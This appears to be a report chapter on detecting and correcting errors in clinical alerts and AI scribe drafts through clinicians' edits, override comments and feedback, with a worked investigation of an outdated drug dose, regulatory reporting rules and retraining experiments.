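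The feedback link was much faster than the helpdesk in at least one case. To make it easier to take a screenshot, someone had temporarily set an alert about a group of antidepressants to appear for every adult, and this version went live by mistake. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours. By then it had appeared in 2,042 encounters, whereas it normally appeared in one or two a day.

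In another case, a single override comment exposed a faulty alert. The alert warned that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, but a user wrote that the patient "already received beta blocker". The drug was carvedilol, which was missing from this alert's list too. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97% less often. One reader could check the comment against the chart and see, without a statistical test, that the same fault would affect every patient on carvedilol.

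Rules have also repeatedly mishandled a drug's route (whether it is swallowed, injected or dropped into the eye). At Partners, doctors complained about reminders to measure blood levels of cyclosporine in patients who used it only as eye drops. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine route-related faults from several organisations. Some of the faults produced false alerts and others suppressed correct ones.

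Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, and up to half an hour more on charts. Much of what they read isn't feedback. Some users typed their passwords into the comment box. Others left instructions for colleagues. One such note said that a patient's implant was safe for an MRI scan, but it never reached the people doing the scan. The feedback links produced a higher proportion of useful comments because users could see what the links were for. The team couldn't act on a frowning face without a comment, and a thumbs-down button on an AI draft would probably have the same problem.

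### Comments on an AI scribe at UCSF

The closest equivalent for AI drafts is the study mentioned earlier of Abridge's scribe at UCSF. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 55 of 470 physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 encounters. Aaron and colleagues could group override comments by rule because each belongs to a particular one, but a comment on a note can concern anything, so Dai and colleagues had to work out the topics from the text.

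They did this in two stages. First, software turned all the comments into embeddings and clustered them. The researchers read the clusters and removed four that seemed irrelevant to safety. One consisted of the single word "comprehensive", another contained fragments such as "Hi", and a third praised the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome". They then clustered the remaining 390 comments again. The second stage was worthwhile because the first had left 148 comments unsorted as "noise", including many about safety. In the second, every comment ended up in a cluster. (The four clusters contain 92 comments in the appendix, although the main text gives 77 removals, so the counts don't quite match.)

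| Cluster after filtering | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or history attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| History of the present illness, and plan | 28 | 7.2% |

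The medication comments concern misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for changing a dose gradually. They are the largest cluster, at 18.5% of comments, but this figure is not an error rate. The filter also let through complaints about formatting and missing phone numbers for sleep centres, so medication errors would make up a larger share of the comments that concern safety.

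The filter may also have removed evidence of a real problem. One of the four discarded clusters was mostly praise but included a few comments about transcription errors when an interpreter was present. GPT-4o listed interpreters and other languages as a main theme when Dai and colleagues had it summarise all the comments, but not when it summarised only the comments left after filtering. An automatic monitor built this way could overlook errors that mainly affect patients who don't speak English.

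One sleep specialist appears to account for much of the second-largest cluster. The study's most prolific physician, whose specialty the paper doesn't identify, wrote 151 comments, about a third of the total. To limit any one physician's influence, Dai and colleagues kept at most ten comments from each, but a sleep cluster of 13 comments still appeared. At least three of those must have come from someone else, so the problem may not be entirely one person's preference.

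They kept the ten comments closest to the physician's average, which also favors typical complaints over rare ones. If a physician complained 30 times about phone numbers and once about a fatal dose, this method would probably leave out the comment about the dose.

### Why silence is not evidence of safety

Even a serious fault could easily draw no comments at UCSF. If the scribe makes the same dangerous error in 100 encounters, and each has a 1% chance of drawing a comment, the chance that nobody comments is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that all physicians are equally likely to comment, but 88% of them never did. If the error occurs only in a clinic where every physician belongs to that 88%, nobody will comment on it.

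A physician may leave no comment because the note was fine, because they corrected it, or because they missed an error. An edit log would at least distinguish the notes they corrected from the rest.

Asking people directly can reveal other problems. UCSF also surveyed users of several vendors' scribes, and 279 physicians gave written answers. Some described wrong immunisation records, a problem that doesn't appear in any of the cluster summaries from the app.

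### Treating overrides as preferences

A more ambitious idea is to train the software on clinicians' disagreements. Developers already train language models on people's choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Singh and colleagues propose treating an override as such a choice. If the software recommends one treatment and the clinician orders another, the clinician has in effect judged the second to be better for this patient. The researchers work at Altitude, a company that was using such recommendations in patient care. They describe a framework but report no results, and say that tests are underway.

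They don't assume that every override is right. They divide overrides into five types:

- **Context:** the clinician knows something about the patient that the software doesn't.
- **Judgment:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but has no time or staff to act now.
- **Protocol:** a local rule requires something else.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the recommendation.

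These types would also be useful for sorting edits. Context overrides resemble edits prompted by the potassium result that the scribe couldn't see, while knowledge errors are most likely to appear in judgment overrides. Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so software would have to infer the type.

The last type matters because many clinicians may reject good advice. In one of their examples, the software recommends a heart failure drug that guidelines support, and 35 of 50 primary care clinicians override it because they aren't confident about starting it. A system that learned from the majority would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and try to prevent it by giving more weight to skilled clinicians:

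P(clinician prefers a to r) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here r is the recommendation, a is the clinician's alternative, and R is the value of each. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The clinician's estimated skill, κ, runs from 0 to 1. If the alternative is one unit better, a clinician with β = 3 will prefer it about 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only about 62% of the time. The more skilled clinician's choice is therefore better evidence of which treatment is right.

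Whether the weighting corrects the result for the heart drug depends on the settings. Suppose the 35 clinicians who override it have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept it have a skill of 1. In a simple weighted vote with β₀ = β₁ = 1, the overrides count for 35 × 1.2 = 42 and the acceptances for 15 × 2 = 30, so the overrides still win, wrongly. With β₁ = 4, the acceptances win by 75 to 63. The full model is more complicated than this vote, but someone still has to choose β₀ and β₁.

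A more serious problem is that when the system's medical knowledge is wrong, it rates the clinicians who correct it as less skilled. It scores each clinician's skill by how well its current estimate of the right treatment predicts their choices. Suppose the software has an outdated blood pressure threshold, and only five of 50 doctors have read the new guideline. Those five keep overriding the software, so it lowers their skill scores and gives their overrides less weight.

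Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' later outcomes. That could work in principle, but the effects of a blood pressure threshold may take years to appear. Doctors may also override the software more often for sicker patients, who would do worse anyway, so the comparison needs careful statistical adjustment. If the software has stopped making a recommendation, nobody can override it, so the log will contain no evidence that dropping the recommendation was a mistake.

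Acceptances are also weak evidence, even from experts. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Giving their agreement heavy weight would have reinforced many of the AI's errors.

The history of alerts suggests a more modest use of disagreement, as a reason to investigate. When a doctor wrote that a patient was already on carvedilol, the reviewers checked the chart and drug list and found that the doctor was right. When users of a new set of sepsis alerts at one of the two hospital systems kept insisting that their patients weren't septic, the team concluded that the main problem was that the alerts didn't explain why they had appeared. It rewrote the text without changing how often the alerts appeared. In both cases the objections led to a useful repair, but only because somebody investigated before changing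 the software. A system that learned automatically from the sepsis complaints might have suppressed the alerts.

### Edits, overrides and comments compared

| | Edits to drafts | Overrides of alerts | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most drafts (85% of notes in the UC Davis pilot) | Any alert that appears, but none that fails to appear | About 1% of encounters at UCSF |
| Detail | The exact words before and after, without a reason | The action, sometimes with a reason from a menu | Often the fault, and sometimes its cause |
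| Effort for clinicians | None beyond their usual work | A click or two | Typing during a busy clinic |
| Effort for reviewers | High, because most edits aren't corrections | Low to count, high to interpret | Moderate, because the numbers are small |
| Main biases | Personal style, and errors that clinicians miss | Fatigue, workload and postponed decisions | A few people write most of them |

A comment can reveal a fault that would be hard to recognise among thousands of edits, but it can't show how common the fault is. If one physician at UCSF complains that the scribe garbles instructions for reducing a steroid dose, a reviewer could search the edit log for similar corrections by the 415 physicians who never comment. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest looking for more data on problems that first appear in clinicians' feedback. But finding few matching edits wouldn't prove that the complaint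 reflected only one physician's preference, because most clinicians may have missed the error.

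## Reviewing a flagged pattern and correcting its cause

An alarm, a cluster of similar edits or an angry comment only points to a possible error. Someone still has to read the texts, decide whether the software was wrong, find the cause, and trace the patients whose records already contain the error. Researchers have published very little about how hospitals do this for AI drafts, and most of what exists is guidance rather than results.

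### Reading the flagged edits

Suppose a control chart flags 200 corrected anticoagulant doses. A reviewer takes 30 at random and compares each draft with its source. The source is the recording for a visit note, the patient's chart for a discharge summary, and the patient's message, chart and current guidelines for a portal reply. Suppose the draft was wrong in 18 of the 30. In seven others the doctor changed the prescription after the visit, in three the doctor wrote the same dose in another form, and in two the doctor replaced a correct dose with a wrong one. Those two need correcting immediately because the error is in the signed note.

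With 18 real errors in 30, probably between 85 and 150 of the 200 corrections fixed an error in the draft. That range is wide, but it is enough to justify an investigation. The reviewer should also read some uncorrected drafts from the same weeks that give an anticoagulant dose. If any contain the same error, it has already reached patients' records, and the investigation is much more urgent.

The reviewer has to secure the evidence quickly. According to the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, some AI scribe vendors delete audio immediately and others keep it for about 90 days. Vendors keep transcripts for anywhere from seven days to indefinitely. A hospital that suspects a fault should ask the vendor the same day to stop deleting data from the affected visits.

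Two people should then independently rate how severe each real error is, since clinicians often disagree about this. They could use a scale like the one from 0 to 5 that physicians used in the UC Davis pilot. The rating should reflect the harm the error could have done if nobody had corrected it, because the next clinician may miss the same kind of error.

CHAI recommends a safety review and a root-cause analysis (a search for the underlying fault) after a single error in a signed note, if that error could cause moderate or severe harm. A hospital that follows this recommendation doesn't need to wait for a pattern before it acts. But it can only review errors that somebody finds, and a hospital that never audits its notes will find very few.

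### Whether to switch the function off

A hospital can often stop a fault without switching off the whole tool. It could block drafts about one drug, remove one section of the note, return to the previous model version, or show clinicians a warning. The right choice depends on how much harm the error could do, how many clinicians are missing it, and how much work the measure would create. Removing the medication plan from drafts for two weeks seems justified if an AI scribe reverses instructions to stop an anticoagulant, but almost any suspension would be excessive if it misspells the names of referring doctors.

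Few published thresholds exist for this decision. CHAI proposes some for speech recognition, based on the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the software gets wrong. If the rates for two groups of speakers differ by more than 10 percentage points, CHAI recommends a repair and a new test before the hospital continues to use the software. For an overlapping measure, the limit is 15 points, above which the hospital should not extend the software to the affected patients. Both measures cover accents and dialects, so a scribe with a gap of 12 points would fail one and pass the other. CHAI describes these limits as practical guardrails and says no universal clinical cut-off exists.

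A warning to clinicians is the weakest option, partly because it relies on their attention, which has already failed. But it is also the quickest, and a hospital can send it while the review group is still deciding what to block.

### Who sits on the review

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a general framework that divides human oversight of AI into layers. A doctor who corrects a draft provides "real-time" oversight of one output. "Systemic" oversight means watching many outputs and changing the system or the way people use it, and "compliance" oversight means enforcing rules and contracts. They stress that oversight must be explicitly assigned. An edit log records plenty of real-time oversight, but it provides no systemic oversight unless the hospital assigns someone to read it.

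The reviewers need several kinds of expertise. For a suspected dose error, a sensible group would include a doctor from the affected specialty, a pharmacist, an analyst who can search the log, and someone with the authority to switch the function off. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires English health organisations to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and keep a hazard log, which records known dangers and what the organisation has done about them. The organisation should record any recurring error in drafts in this hazard log.

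The group needs help from the vendor's engineers, who may be the only people who can find the cause. But the vendor shouldn't decide whether the fault is serious, because it has an interest in the answer. NHS England similarly tells organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and to compare the supplier's reported performance with what they observe themselves.

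Clinicians can explain why they made an edit, which the log usually doesn't record. If reviewers ask three of the doctors within a few days what they based the change on, they may save hours of searching. Doctors also need a simple way to report errors they notice after signing. The hospital should tell everyone who corrected or reported the error what the review found, because people are less likely to keep reporting errors if they never hear back.

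### How different causes show up in the log

Faults with different causes tend to leave different traces. The table lists five common ones, each with a test that could confirm the cause.

| Cause | Typical trace | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Clinicians replace drugs or numbers with others that sound similar | Compare the recording with the transcript, before the language model used it |
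| Model update | Corrections jump on one date, in drafts from the new version | Run the same recordings through both versions |
| Missing data feed | Clinicians at one site keep adding the same kind of fact, such as laboratory results | Check what data the software received at that site |
| Template | One specialty keeps correcting the same section | Draft the same visits with another template |
| Outdated knowledge | Many clinicians make the same change after a guideline revision | Give the software the new guideline and draft the text again |

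A fault can leave more than one of these traces. The methotrexate fault in the ten invented clinics left two, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and the corrections began after an update. Both explanations could be right if the update included a new speech recogniser. A cluster of corrections from one specialty can also mislead reviewers. Rheumatologists prescribe a lot of methotrexate, so most of the corrections might come from their clinics even though their template is fine. The tests therefore matter more than the traces, and each test should change only one thing.

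Outdated knowledge differs from the other causes because the drafts stay the same and only the clinicians' response changes. If drafts from before the first correction contain the same statement and nobody objected to it, the reviewer should look for a new guideline.

Published accounts of real scribe errors seldom include a confirmed cause. One patient told Healthwatch England that a scribe had replaced their drug with a similarly named one. This suggests a speech recognition error, but a language model can also confuse two names. Jinoos Yazdany had stopped tacrolimus when the scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus", an error that could have had almost any cause. Jodyn Platt, a researcher at the University of Michigan, showed a stranger example in slides published with Lee's. The AI-written text stated that a patient had no pain when lifting her leg to get in and out of a car, then repeated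 this for a bus, a skateboard, a kayak, a yacht and dozens of other vehicles. The language model had presumably got stuck in a loop, because a clinician and patient are unlikely to have discussed all of these.

There is no known published case of a hospital tracing a group of edits to AI drafts back to a confirmed fault. The older prescribing alerts offer better evidence that reviewers can trace disagreements to a cause. In one case, reviewers found that carvedilol was missing from a list of beta blockers.

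### One outdated dose, from alarm to cause

To illustrate such an investigation, suppose that the regulator lowered the maximum daily dose of the invented drug X from 40 mg to 20 mg on April 1. The hospital counts matching corrections to portal replies once a month and reviews any group of three or more. Clinicians changed 40 mg to 20 mg once in April, twice in May and seven times in June, so June's count starts a review.

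A pharmacist reads all ten pairs. In each, a patient asked how much of drug X they could take, the draft said up to 40 mg a day, and the clinician changed the number to 20. The ten clinicians work at six clinics, so the cause is unlikely to be one doctor's habit or one site's data. None of the patients had mentioned a limit. The pharmacist looks up the current guidance and confirms that the clinicians were right.

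The analyst then searches for every draft that gave a limit for drug X, including those that nobody corrected.

| Period | Drafts that gave 40 mg as the limit | Corrected to 20 mg | Sent unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 35 | 0 | 35 (correct at the time) |
| April | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| May | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| June | 15 | 7 | 8 |

The drafts were the same before and after April 1, and the vendor made no updates that spring. Corrections became more common, probably because more doctors had heard about the new limit. This suggests the drafts rely on outdated knowledge. It also means clinicians have sent the wrong limit to 30 patients since April.

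The group doesn't yet know where the number comes from, but it blocks drafts about the dose of drug X that afternoon to stop the harm. The software writes about four such drafts a week, and in June clinicians were still missing the error in about half of them, so leaving the drafts on during a three-week investigation would mean about six more wrong replies. With the block in place, clinicians have to write about four replies a week by hand.

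The 40 mg limit could come from the patients' charts, a drug guide the software uses, or the language model's training. To find out which, the vendor runs the ten patients' messages through the system again in a test environment. The system drafts each reply five times, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

| Test | Drafts that give 40 mg, out of 50 |
|---|---|
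| Same settings as in June | 48 |
| Without the patients' charts | 47 |
| With charts and the current edition of the drug guide | 1 |
| With charts and the old edition again | 48 |

Removing the charts makes almost no difference, while replacing the drug guide nearly eliminates the error. The last test rules out a coincidence, such as someone changing another setting between runs. The vendor checks the guide and finds that its automatic download failed in January, so the software has been using an old edition since then.

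If the new guide had made no difference, the group would have suspected the model. The vendor could then put the new limit directly into the model's instructions. If the drafts still listed 40 mg, the model would be failing to use information it had received, and a newer guide would not fix the problem.

Finding the cause also reveals errors that were missing from the log. The pharmacist compares the two editions of the guide and finds six other drugs with changed doses. The log contains only one correction across all six, which nobody would have investigated. Patients rarely ask about some of these drugs, and doctors may not have heard about the changes. A review that only told the software to write 20 mg for drug X would have left those six errors in place.

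### Finding the texts that still contain the error

Besides repairing the software, the hospital has to find the 30 patients who received the wrong limit and check what they are taking, starting with anyone whose prescription exceeds 20 mg a day. Some will have ignored the message or already been on a lower dose. A clinician should phone the others, because they might not read a second portal message.

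The number of corrections gives a rough idea of how many uncorrected texts to expect. If c is the correction rate from an audit, then:

uncorrected texts ≈ corrections × (1 − c) ÷ c

If clinicians corrected one-third of the faulty texts, about the rate physicians achieved in the simulation with faulty portal replies, the hospital would expect ten corrections to leave 20 texts uncorrected. A search that finds only three is probably missing some. For instance, a search for "40 mg" would miss a reply that told the patient to take two tablets twice a day. Searchers should therefore look for every text that mentions the drug, then narrow the results by reading them or with a language model's help.

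Errors in visit notes are harder to contain because they are copied into other records. A slide by the physician John Lee shows an error moving from a scribe's note into the patient's problem list, then into a disease registry and an analytics database. In the methotrexate case, correcting the original note would leave "50 mg" in every referral letter and discharge summary it had already been copied into. The hospital would also have to search those documents and tell any outside doctor who had received one with the error.

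The correction should appear as a dated amendment that leaves the original wording readable. Another doctor may have acted on the wrong dose, and anyone who later investigates that decision needs to see the note as it was at the time.

### Telling the vendor

A vendor can act much faster on a report that contains the drafts and their corrections, with patients' details removed, along with the software versions, the dates, the number of affected drafts and the severity ratings. The hospital should ask the vendor for the cause and the repair date, and ask whether other customers have the same fault. For drug X, every customer whose software uses the old drug guide is probably sending patients the same wrong limit.

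The hospital's contract determines what it can do if the vendor is slow to fix a problem. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital trusts co-signed by the head of the medical device regulator, tells boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and address problems, including when the AI model is updated. The letter doesn't mention edit logs, so a trust could follow it without ever seeing an AI draft alongside the clinician's final version.

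### Incident reporting and device status

Whether anyone has to report an error outside the hospital depends largely on whether the law counts the software as a medical device. Device manufacturers generally must report serious incidents to a regulator. In the United States, Great Britain and Australia, most AI scribes appear not to count as devices as long as they only record and summarise.

In the United States, hospitals must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death, and notify the manufacturer when one may have caused a serious injury. But the legal definition of a device excludes software for administrative support, which probably includes a scribe that only documents a visit. Anyone can still send the FDA a voluntary report through its MedWatch programme, and hospitals can share incidents with a patient safety organisation,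 which collects them under legal confidentiality protections. Neither route requires a hospital to report a wrong draft that a clinician corrected.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) bases medical device status on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, according to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on July 29, 2026. Software that transcribes or summarises a consultation, suggests billing or diagnostic codes for conditions that someone named aloud, or drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record is not a device. Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself, is a device. An ordinary summarising scribe also becomes a device if its manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis, even though an identical product without the claim is not one.

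In the MHRA's examples, the scribes that are not devices aren't meant to provide information beyond what people discussed in the visit. The scribe that added an outdated blood pressure threshold to a note did so. Under the guidance, however, unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new intended purpose. A scribe could therefore make knowledge errors, such as accidentally adding outdated medical advice to notes, and remain outside device regulation.

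NHS England says that a device manufacturer must report serious incidents to MHRA, including events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. Ten methotrexate overdoses that doctors caught in the draft could well meet that description. The maker of a scribe that isn't a device has no such duty. Hospitals in England can still record the error in their local incident systems, which feed the national Learn from Patient Safety Events database. They should also report concerns about devices through MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Suppliers of digital products to the health service must meet a clinical safety standard whether or not the product is a device.

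The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that the guidance leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and trusts instead of sharing it within a regulated framework. It also warned that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. When it announced the guidance, MHRA (2026) emphasised that the law had not changed. The rules may change later, since MHRA has accepted all 44 recommendations that a national commission on AI in healthcare made in September 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The commission's priorities include stronger checks after products reach the market and a better culture of safety reporting, but its recommendations have no immediate legal effect.

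Australia makes almost the same distinction. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) treats a scribe as a medical device if it recommends diagnoses, treatments or tests, but not if it only records and summarises. If an update adds such a function, the developer must remove the function, stop supplying the product until the TGA has registered it, or qualify for an exemption for software that only supports a clinician's decision. Barry Nilsson's *TGA Implements New Medical Device Regulations For Adverse Event Reporting* (2025) describes new rules the TGA announced that year on reporting harm from medical devices, but these presumably don't cover a scribe that isn't a device.

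Australia has gone further than the others in checking what scribes on the market do. In August 2026, after a year of discussions with vendors, the regulator said it would begin compliance action against suppliers whose scribes work as medical devices without approval. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), Tracey Duffy, who heads the regulator's product quality division, said the review had found products influencing clinicians' decisions and a lack of controls for monitoring foreseeable risks. She also complained about a lack of transparency and of feedback from products already in use. Clinicians' edits are an obvious source of such feedback, though Duffy didn't mention them.

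### What organisations do, and what they have published

UCSF has one of the better-documented monitoring programmes. According to Yazdany's slides, its Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC) is meant to cover areas including use, workflow, automation bias, loss of clinical skills, and the experience of staff and patients. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring Framework* explains how the health system chose its measures for AI scribes. Staff first collected candidate measures from earlier studies. A panel of AI officers, informatics specialists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. Measures that scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility went forward, and smaller groups worked out the samples, data and analysis each would need.

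This is a sensible way to choose measures, but it isn't evidence that they detect faults. UCSF shares the measures only on request. The feasibility score could also exclude useful measures, such as comparing signed notes with recordings, which takes far more work than counting how many doctors use the scribe. According to Yazdany's slides, her team is building language models to tag critical safety events in physicians' comments, but the slides include no information on how well the models work.

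CHAI's framework is the most detailed set of recommendations. It recommends that organisations keep a tamper-evident record of the model version and safety settings used at each visit, so that after an incident they can reconstruct what happened. But it includes no measure of clinicians' edits, so an organisation could follow it fully without comparing any drafts with the signed notes, although it would have to check samples of notes for errors in other ways.

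CHAI takes many of its thresholds from earlier studies, and some of them are lenient. Before a scribe goes live, its drafts should contain well under 3.0 errors per case that could do moderate or severe harm, because that was the rate in a study of simulated visits. A scribe that made one such error in every draft would arguably meet this standard. For signed notes, the target is zero known clinically significant errors. Because only known errors count, a hospital could meet this target simply by not looking for them. CHAI warns that its benchmarks are reference points rather than universal pass marks, and that organisations should set their own.

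The vendor Abridge says it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments after it releases a model. But it doesn't appear to have published how many faults this monitoring has found or missed, or how quickly it found them.

| Organisation | Stated practice | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF | A panel chose measures for scribes, and staff are building software to tag safety events | An analysis of physicians' comments, and figures for note length |
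| CHAI | Recommended measures, thresholds and responses | None known from hospitals that have applied them |
| Abridge | Monitoring of edits, ratings and comments | A scheme for classifying edits, and an experiment on simulated edits |

Monitoring also needs people who can act on the results. Lee contrasts hospitals' claims with what happens in practice, and describes monitoring after launch as "Dashboards no one has staff to act on." This is one speaker's opinion, but the alert that malfunctioned for more than three years at Brigham and Women's Hospital suggests it is plausible.

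### Retraining the model on clinicians' edits

Once a vendor has thousands of corrected drafts, it could train the model to write more like them. Jeong and colleagues tested this with their simulated edits to hospital-course summaries. They retrained three small language models, each on edited versions of its own drafts, and compared each model's summaries from before and after retraining.

Training on the raw edits made the summaries score better on one measure and worse on another. MEDCON measures, from 0 to 1, how well the medical terms in a summary match those in a clinician's summary. A separate accuracy score, from 1 to 5, measures whether the patient's earlier notes support what the summary says.

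| Model | MEDCON before | MEDCON after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

The retrained models had learned to include the kinds of detail that clinicians add, such as a recent test result, even when the notes didn't contain that detail. Anyone who checked only MEDCON would have concluded that all three models had improved, even though the researchers had removed unsupported statements from the clinicians' summaries before calculating the score.

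The researchers then filtered the edits before training, restoring the draft's wording wherever the model's input didn't support a clinical edit. This largely avoided the loss of accuracy and kept much of the improvement in MEDCON. When they removed unsupported edits gradually, the summaries became steadily more faithful to the notes. Qwen's summaries also grew from an average of 109 words to 220, which suggests that the filtered training didn't work simply by making the models cautious.

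A stricter filter also undid edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's taste. For Qwen and Llama, it gave the best scores for faithfulness to the notes, but agreement with clinicians' summaries improved less. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten admissions and judged which were better supported by the patient's notes. They preferred the original model to the one trained on raw edits in eight of the ten. They rated the model trained with the basic filter at least as good as the original in nine, and the one trained with the stricter filter in six. Ten admissions are too few to choose between the filters, but the model trained on raw edits fairly clearly did worse than either filtered one.

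The main findings mostly held when the researchers filtered the simulated edits with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5. A vendor would still have to repeat the comparison on real edits before relying on it.

With a knowledge error, this filter would treat the new limit for drug X as unsupported and restore 40 mg, so the vendor would train the model to keep making the mistake. Training on raw edits might teach the model the new limit, but it would also lead the model to invent more facts. The vendor could avoid this by giving both the filter and the model the current drug guide, so that the correction counts as supported. But the hypothetical tests with drug X suggest that once the model has the current guide, it may not need retraining.

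### Checking that the repair worked

Corrections will probably fall after a repair, but that alone is not enough reason to close the case, because clinicians who hear about the repair may check less carefully. Suppose clinicians corrected half of the errors before the repair. If the repair removes only half of the errors, and clinicians then correct a quarter of the rest, corrections fall by 75% but the errors that reach patients fall by only 25%.

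If the hospital warns clinicians about the error, they may check more carefully, and corrections could rise even though the drafts have improved.

The count might also fall for reasons unrelated to the software or to clinicians' attention. Patients may ask about drug X less often once the lower limit is no longer news. The hospital investigated because June's count was unusually high, and counts tend to return toward normal after such a month. While the temporary block is in place, there are no drafts to correct, so the count from those weeks can't show whether the repair worked.

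A better test is for the vendor to run the old messages through the repaired system many times and for a pharmacist to check the drafts against current guidance. The test should count how many drafts give the right limit, not just how many avoid the wrong one. A model that now replies "ask your pharmacist about the dose" makes no error that a clinician would correct, but it doesn't answer the patient's question.

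The old messages aren't enough, because someone may have adjusted the system until it handled those ten. The hospital should also check new drafts, both edited and unedited. If it finds no errors in n drafts, the true error rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n. With 50 clean drafts, the rate could still be as high as 6%, and the hospital would need 300 to be reasonably sure that it is below 1%. For drug X, at four drafts a week, that would take almost a year and a half, so most of the evidence has to come from test messages that pharmacists write. These should include questions about the other six drugs in the outdated guide.

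The vendor should run the same messages before every later update and whenever it replaces the drug guide. The download that failed in January could fail again, and by then the clinicians who caught the error may have stopped looking for it.
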